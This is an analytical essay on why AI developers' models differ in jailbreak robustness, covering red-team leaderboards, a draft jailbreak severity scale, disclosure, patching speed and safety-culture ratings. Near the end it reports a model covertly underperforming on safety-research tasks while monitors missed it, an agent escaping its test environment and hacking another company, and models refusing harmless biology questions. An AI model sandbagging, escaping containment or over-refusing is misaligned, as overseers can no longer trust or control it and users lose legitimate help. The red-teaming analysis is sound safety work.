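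The new classifier probably doesn't explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. It targets one method of getting help with cybersecurity, so it can't explain why FAR.AI also found none in biology, chemistry, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored zero, in a test that began before Fable 5 returned. Anthropic writes that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, so Amazon's method would not have counted as one by Anthropic's definition.

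Franco's study gives some independent support. An earlier version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, dates from 16 June, while Fable 5 was suspended, so the attacks on Fable 5 must have taken place before Anthropic added the new classifier. Only 0.3% of attempts on cybersecurity requests succeeded, which left little for the classifier to improve. HackAgent's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't prove that the original Fable 5 would have scored zero on the leaderboard, but it makes a large change unlikely.

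Anthropic can also loosen safeguards after release. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it wants to give more researchers access through better classifiers and trusted-access programmes. A zero in biology from July may therefore not hold for a later version of the model released under the same name.

### A draft scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

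| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or remains confidential | Already public |

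The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then may raise it but not lower it. The assessor may raise it if the jailbreak produced something severe enough to matter by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak combines dangerously with other known weaknesses, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. If Anthropic is right that many other models could do everything in Amazon's report, this rule would classify the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal from the market as informational. Someone who thought the method might have produced more would give it a capability score above zero, and the other three scores would then count. The disagreement is therefore about one measurement, which the developer is usually best placed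 to make but has the most reason to keep low. Amazon helped draft the framework, which provides some balance, but the scale would be more credible if someone other than the developer assigned this score.

Patching speed should also be judged against the draft's severity levels. A developer may be using its staff sensibly if it leaves a CJS-0 jailbreak unpatched for months, but leaving a CJS-4 jailbreak for a day may be reckless. Counting unpatched jailbreaks without regard to severity would penalise developers for setting priorities. Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and says it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

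The same jailbreak might deserve a higher severity level at a company that can't fix it soon than at one that can retrain a classifier within days. It might also become more severe overnight if someone posts it online, because it would be easier to discover.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, argue in AI Frontiers that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. They want AI companies to adopt the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, explores the same idea.

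Between a jailbreak's discovery and its repair, the researcher has to decide to report it and find someone to receive the report. The developer then has to reproduce the jailbreak, judge how much it matters, build a fix, and check that the fix doesn't block too many legitimate requests. If a researcher waits a month to report a finding for fear of losing an account, the public is exposed for that month, but the delay doesn't mean the developer's engineers are slow. The company still deserves some of the blame if it gave researchers good reason to keep quiet.

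Developers also respond to jailbreak reports very differently. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, one developer replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. Sometimes the roles were reversed for a different kind of finding. Gleave didn't name the companies, so his account can't be used to rank them. It does suggest that some differences in patching reflect what developers decide is worth fixing, not only how fast their teams can work.

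Better disclosure could make a good developer look worse for a while. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A company with such a programme will probably learn of more jailbreaks than one without. If it publishes them, its model will look less robust, just as developers that cooperate with government institutes have more failures on record.

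### How quickly developers patch

No public dataset seems to compare how long different developers take to patch jailbreaks. There are only scattered cases, and they measure different things.

OpenAI took one business day to fix the attack that CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent, but that attack relied partly on ordinary software bugs, which engineers can often fix faster than they can retrain a safeguard. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back 19 days after the export order, but this period includes government tests and negotiations, so building the classifier must have taken less time. Comparing these two times directly would make OpenAI look far faster for reasons that have little to do with either company's engineers.

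Google was one of the companies that made fixes after FAR.AI disclosed its persuasion results, but the problem returned in Gemini 3 Pro. A record of patch times would have counted Google's fix as a success, so testers would also need to check whether each fix still works in the next release.

The speed of patching also depends on the kind of safeguard. Gleave explained that developers can retrain separate classifiers cheaply and quickly, whereas retraining the main model is slow and expensive. A company that relies on the model's own refusals may have to wait for its next release to fix a vulnerability that a company with good classifiers could fix in days. Google and SpaceXAI, whose systems did no visible screening of cyber requests in FAR.AI's test, may have lacked one of the safeguards that are easiest to update.

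### Is fast patching a sign of investment?

Those who treat patching speed as a distortion can argue that much of it lies outside a developer's control. The timing of a patch depends on when somebody finds the jailbreak and whether they report it, and a test reflects the patch only if it is run afterwards. More people look for weaknesses in popular models, so the developers of those models get more free reports than smaller companies do. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon found the bypass, and Anthropic couldn't sell access to the model until it had satisfied the Commerce Department. Any company in that position would have hurried, whatever its attitude to safety. Anthropic thought the bypass posed little danger, so the speed of the repair is almost no evidence of how it ranks dangers.

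Patches can also be shallow. If a developer blocks each reported prompt within hours but never investigates why it worked, its model will do well against old attacks and badly against new ones. Tests that reuse old attacks will then overstate how much the developer's safeguards have improved.

Fast patching can also be evidence of safety investment, because a company can't respond quickly unless it has prepared. It needs classifiers that it can retrain separately from the model, people to read reports and reproduce attacks, and tests that show whether a fix will annoy customers. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch by reassigning staff. This was before the export order, so the order can't have prompted it. The extra staff presumably helped the company build the new classifier in under three weeks.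 Fast patching also protects people, since a jailbreak that works for two days can do less harm than one that works for two months. A comparison affected by patching speed is therefore partly measuring a real difference in safety.

How much fast patching protects people depends on how hard the next jailbreak is to find. Suppose an attacker needs F days to find one, uses it until the developer patches it T days later, and then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

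T / (F + T)

Gleave estimates that experts now need on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the leading companies' models. If finding one takes three weeks, cutting the time to patch from eight weeks to two lowers the share of time an attacker has a working jailbreak from 73% to 40%. If finding one takes only a day, the same change lowers it only from 98% to 93%. Patching individual jailbreaks therefore helps a developer much more when its model is already hard to break.

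Patching speed is an unlikely explanation for the largest gap in FAR.AI's test. Universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 cost an average of $58 each, so an attacker whose jailbreak was patched could soon find another. To catch up with Claude or GPT by patching, SpaceXAI would have had to fix hundreds of combinations one by one. A safeguard that detects what the attacks have in common would be much more efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol had been public about as briefly as Grok 4.5, so OpenAI had no great advantage in patching after launch, although it did repair weaknesses that UK AISI had found before release.

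Differences between well-defended models are harder to interpret. If a test finds one jailbreak in one model and none in another, the second developer may simply have learned of its model's weakness a week earlier. FAR.AI could investigate this better than most testers because it knows which attacks it disclosed to each developer and when. It could rerun those attacks every week, along with new ones that work in a similar way. A model whose developer had blocked only the disclosed attacks would still fail on the new ones, while a model whose developer had repaired the underlying weakness would resist both.

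## Whether robustness tracks investment or safety culture

The choice of attacks, product policy, model age and patching speed poorly explain why Google's and SpaceXAI's models were so much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so unequal effort is the leading explanation. But this conclusion rests on the weakness of the alternatives, and there may be a better explanation that nobody has thought of. We should therefore also look for direct evidence of what the companies spent and how carefully they behave elsewhere.

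### The case for investment

FAR.AI calls security a choice because the missing defences are already well known. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering requests and responses independently of the model, making the model follow the priority order of its instructions, and testing it against combined attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that "reasonable investment" and better engineering would have stopped the successful attacks.

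Other developers already run these defences, so they are possible, but a company may not be able to install them quickly. When FAR.AI ran its tests in July 2026, Anthropic had been running layered safeguards for about 14 months and OpenAI for about 12. If such systems take a year to mature, as Gleave says, a company that started six months later with twice the budget could still be behind. The gap would then reflect when the company began to take jailbreaks seriously, and not necessarily how seriously it takes them now.

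Google's results are better evidence that robustness reflects a company's choices. Random search found no universal jailbreak against Gemini in biology, but it found them in all four other domains. Google had the same skill and wealth in every domain, so neither can explain the difference. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave gave two less damning explanations. Early voluntary commitments concentrated on biology, so every developer began there. Chemistry is also harder to restrict, because international conventions already list the chemical weapons agents, and manufacturing them, which is the sensitive part, overlaps with ordinary industry. Both points are fair, but Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same difficulty, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against their models in chemistry.

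Davies credits the progress in safeguards more to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra robustness training, than to rising capability. Davies has a better view of the causes than most outsiders because the UK AISI team has tested models from most of the leading developers and helped some of them with fixes. This expert testimony doesn't include spending figures, and it is more direct evidence about why safeguards improved over time than about why one company is ahead of another.

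### What developers disclose about their spending

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of its classifiers, and reported that a later version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. That much extra computing on a widely used product costs real money. But the figures predate Anthropic's May 2025 launch of the classifiers, and the amount of extra computing may have changed a great deal since.

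Bounties are easier to compare, because companies publish the terms. The Future of Life Institute collected them for its July 2026 index:

| Developer | Top reward | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35,000 | New universal jailbreaks for harmful biological questions |
| Meta | $30,000 | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data |
| OpenAI | $25,000 | The first universal jailbreak to clear five biology questions on GPT-5.5 (April to June 2026) |
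| Google | $20,000 | AI vulnerabilities and abuse, with the most for "rogue actions" by flagship products |
| SpaceXAI | $20,000 | Conventional security flaws; model behaviour and AI safety are out of scope |

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, are the only two of the four developers that offer a set reward for a universal jailbreak. SpaceXAI, whose model did worst, won't pay for one. This pattern is consistent with robustness tracking investment, but a bounty costs the developer nothing unless someone claims it, and even then the reward is small compared with one engineer's salary. Both bounties also concern biology, the only domain in which FAR.AI's random search found no difference between the four developers.

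Outside testing before release is another input whose timing can be checked. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and warned OpenAI of its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI responded with updated versions within a week, on 6 November, and released the model on 17 November, about three weeks after SecureBio first received access. Google may do as much. In the institute's survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. SpaceXAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 didn't specify any outside testing.

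The survey also asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported more than ten people. SpaceXAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and the institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

Some of the answers would produce quite a different ranking from the jailbreak tests. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI reported that the work was still in progress. Google may have promised less than the others did, or judged itself less strictly.

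Outsiders still lack the figures that would settle the question, such as each company's annual spending on safeguards, the hours its own staff spend attacking its models, and the share of its computing power that goes to classifiers. Without these figures, they cannot check whether Google spent less than OpenAI on protecting against chemical misuse, or spent as much and got weaker protection. The institute likewise says that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice because companies decide what to disclose.

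### Do independent ratings agree?

If jailbreak resistance reflects a general commitment to safety, the developers that do well on it should also do well on other measures. The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest available test. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on six areas of practice, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. These are the grades for the four developers on FAR.AI's leaderboard:

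| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

The order matches FAR.AI's, and the panel can't have copied it, since FAR.AI published its leaderboard eight weeks after the panel's evidence closed. But the agreement is partly circular, because the grades for current harms draw on several benchmarks that include jailbreaks. These include HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, and Agent Red Teaming, which grew out of Gray Swan's 2025 contest. The institute also justifies one of its other benchmarks by saying that a strong score indicates that the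 company has invested in making its models harmless. Since the overall grade depends partly on jailbreak scores, it isn't fully independent evidence that those scores reflect investment.

Dropping the grades for current harms removes the most obvious overlap and does not change the order of the four developers. In each remaining area, Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI, OpenAI equals or beats Google, and SpaceXAI is last.

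The largest gap in FAR.AI's test is between OpenAI and Google, but in the index those two score close together and the largest gap is between Google and SpaceXAI. If robustness closely followed the quality of a company's safety practices, Gemini should have done nearly as well as GPT in FAR.AI's test. Either Google's documents make its practices look better than they are, or a company can have respectable practices overall and still neglect its defences against jailbreaks.

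DeepSeek, which received an F overall, is a fifth case. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged, which is more revealing than the success rates. Testing a new model against a public jailbreak costs very little, so a shortage of money can't explain the failure. In DeepSeek's defence, it publishes the weights of its best models, so a determined attacker could strip out the safeguards anyway, and the company may have seen little point in strengthening them.

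### How little a handful of companies can prove

Four companies are too few for agreement between two rankings to mean much. There are six ways to pick two companies out of four, so a rating unrelated to robustness would still put Anthropic and OpenAI on top one time in six. The chance that it would also put Google ahead of SpaceXAI is one in twelve. Adding DeepSeek as a fifth company lowers the chance of the same top two to one in ten, although FAR.AI tested DeepSeek separately.

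Listing more traits that the same companies share adds less evidence than it seems to. Anthropic and OpenAI offer bounties for universal jailbreaks, work closely with government institutes and were early to adopt layered safeguards. But any trait that these two companies share and the other two lack would fit the comparison equally well. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco, for instance, but that isn't a reason to think location protects against jailbreaks.

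More companies would help, and the index provides some. It gives Agent Red Teaming results for seven developers, measured as the share of attacks that worked:

| Model | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | Developer's average grade without current harms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0% | 1.9 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 75.8% | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1% | 0.5 |
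| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9% | 0.1 |

The last column averages each company's letter grades, counted from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and excludes the area that contains the jailbreak results. The companies fall in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (identical orders would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two unrelated rankings of seven companies would agree that closely less than 1% of the time.

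Even if the agreement isn't due to chance, it may have a cause other than commitment to safety. A rich company can afford both a good classifier and the staff to write a thorough safety framework, while a small one may have neither. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish the weights of their best models, which affects both columns. The panel also received the benchmark results, and a reviewer who read that attacks on a model worked 90% of the time may have graded its developer's governance more harshly.

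HarmBench scores match the grades less closely. Alibaba, whose overall grade is D-, scored 0.99 out of 1 with Qwen3.6-max, tying GPT-5.5 and beating Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.94. Grok 4.3 scored 0.91, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87, although FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 a few weeks later. Across eight developers, the rank correlation between HarmBench scores and the grades without current harms is 0.75. How well robustness tracks safety practice therefore depends on the jailbreak test.

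### How much a gap should change our minds

A worked example shows how much weight a measured gap can bear. The probabilities are invented. Suppose that, before seeing any test, we think it equally likely that two developers invested unequally in safeguards and that they invested about the same. If they invested unequally, a test has a 0.8 chance of showing a wide gap. If they invested about the same, it still has a 0.3 chance, because the tester's attacks or timing might happen to suit one model. The test then shows a wide gap. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developers invested unequally is now

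(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The gap raises our probability of unequal investment from 50% to 73%, which is a real change but well short of proof. Someone who started at 20% would now be at 40%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3, and a good test makes that ratio larger. FAR.AI tested all four models within a few weeks, used only requests that nearly every model classified as harmful, and tried both random and expert attacks. Equal investment would seldom produce such a wide gap under those conditions, and if the chance of that were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the result would be 89%. But for a difference of a few points between Claude and GPT, the two chances are nearly equal, so the test should barely change our estimate.

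If a second test with the same probabilities also found a wide gap, the figure would rise from 73% to 88%, and a third would raise it to 95%, but only if the tests' errors are independent. If the second test reuses the attacks and the judge of the first, whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second, so a second gap is likely whether or not investment differed. If the chance of a second gap after a first is 0.9 with unequal investment and 0.7 with equal investment, the figure rises only from 73% to 77%, and if the second test merely repeats the first, it stays at 73%.

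FAR.AI's random and expert attacks used the same 67 building blocks, put the same requests to the same models, and relied on the same three graders, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The two results show that the ranking doesn't depend on a lucky draw of combinations, but they can't reveal a fault in the graders, because it would affect both results.

Tests by different organisations can overlap too. Gray Swan runs its Frontier Hazard Tracker with attacks gathered from its own contests, and one of those contests also supplied the Agent Red Teaming benchmark in the Future of Life Institute's index. OpenAI ranks ahead of Google in the contest data, the tracker and the index, but these are not three independent results because all of them rely partly on the same community of attackers. Gray Swan's results and FAR.AI's are closer to independent, since Gray Swan relies on people who adapt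 their attacks and FAR.AI on fixed combinations of mostly public techniques. In Gray Swan's biological misuse test in November 2026, a single attempt had a 6.2% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon and a 2.9% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra. This supports the earlier ranking with newer models, though the roughly twofold difference is much smaller than the gap on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### From investment to culture

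Even if Anthropic and OpenAI invested more, that wouldn't show that they care more about safety when it requires sacrifices. If there is a 73% chance that investment was unequal, and half of such inequalities come from differences in culture, the chance that culture caused the gap is only about 36%.

Companies may spend on safeguards because of pressure from customers, the law or governments. Gleave points out that a developer can afford to block a wide range of questions about biology but not about programming, because coding agents bring in the revenue. California requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model, and the EU's code of practice commits signatories to using such evaluators in most cases. Governments can also intervene directly, as the United States did when its export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

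Regulatory pressure alone can't explain why developers responded so differently, because it falls on all of them, including Google and SpaceXAI, which also operate in California. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered safeguards in May and July 2025, before California passed its law that September and almost a year before the export controls. They may have anticipated regulation, but nobody had yet forced them to add the safeguards.

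Both companies have also had serious failings in other parts of safety, which is a harder problem for the cultural explanation. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI risks, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

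OpenAI reported a failure of its own the following month, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research, and it didn't disclose this. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. In an earlier incident, which The Cognitive Revolution discusses, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Gleave regards the incident as a failure of internal monitoring and stressed that Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

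None of this contradicts the jailbreak results. A classifier that stops strangers from getting help with nerve agents doesn't show whether a model is secretly sabotaging its developer's research. But we would expect a strong safety culture to improve both kinds of safeguard, and a company that monitors its own agents much less closely than its customers looks more like one that has solved a particular problem than one with a strong safety culture. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing result about its own model, which is a sign of safety culture, and so does Anthropic for giving METR evidence that it kept from the public.

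How a company makes decisions is closer to what people mean by culture, and the differences there are smaller or harder to see. On governance, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google a C-. The institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also told the institute that outside safety tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, whereas Meta, which has a lower overall grade, finished them before broad internal use. The institute warns that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document, so even these grades measure culture only indirectly.

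### Costly behaviour and cheap promises

People who treat jailbreak scores as evidence of safety culture have a good reply. Keeping expensive safeguards running for more than a year is an action, whatever the company's motive, while most other evidence about culture consists of statements, such as frameworks promising a risk-aware workplace, which any company can publish. Anthropic's classifiers use computing power on every request they screen and annoy innocent customers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, at first left most of the harmless and borderline questions in SecureBio's biology test unanswered. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model. A developer that accepts such complaints when its competitors don't is showing that it will give up something for safety, or at least for a reputation for safety.

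The reply is strongest where safeguards take a large investment and there is little outside pressure to build them. If a company built its safeguards only to satisfy a regulator, we would expect it to do the minimum and let them decay once attention moved elsewhere. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against Claude or GPT for radiological and nuclear threats or for explosives, which have attracted far less public concern than biology. This is some evidence that the companies took care beyond what critics were likely to check. The contrast between biology and other harms in UK AISI's tests is evidence against this, though those results are at least seven months older and name no company.

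The same companies have treated their promises about the future differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A pledge to pause doesn't restrict a company until it applies, and then it could make the company fall behind its competitors. Classifiers cost a moderate amount to run every day, but they also help sell a product to cautious customers. A company with a strong safety culture might keep the classifiers and drop the pledge if it had come to believe that pausing alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. A company that supports safety only as long as it doesn't threaten its position might do the same, and the two companies' models would get the same score on a jailbreak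 test.
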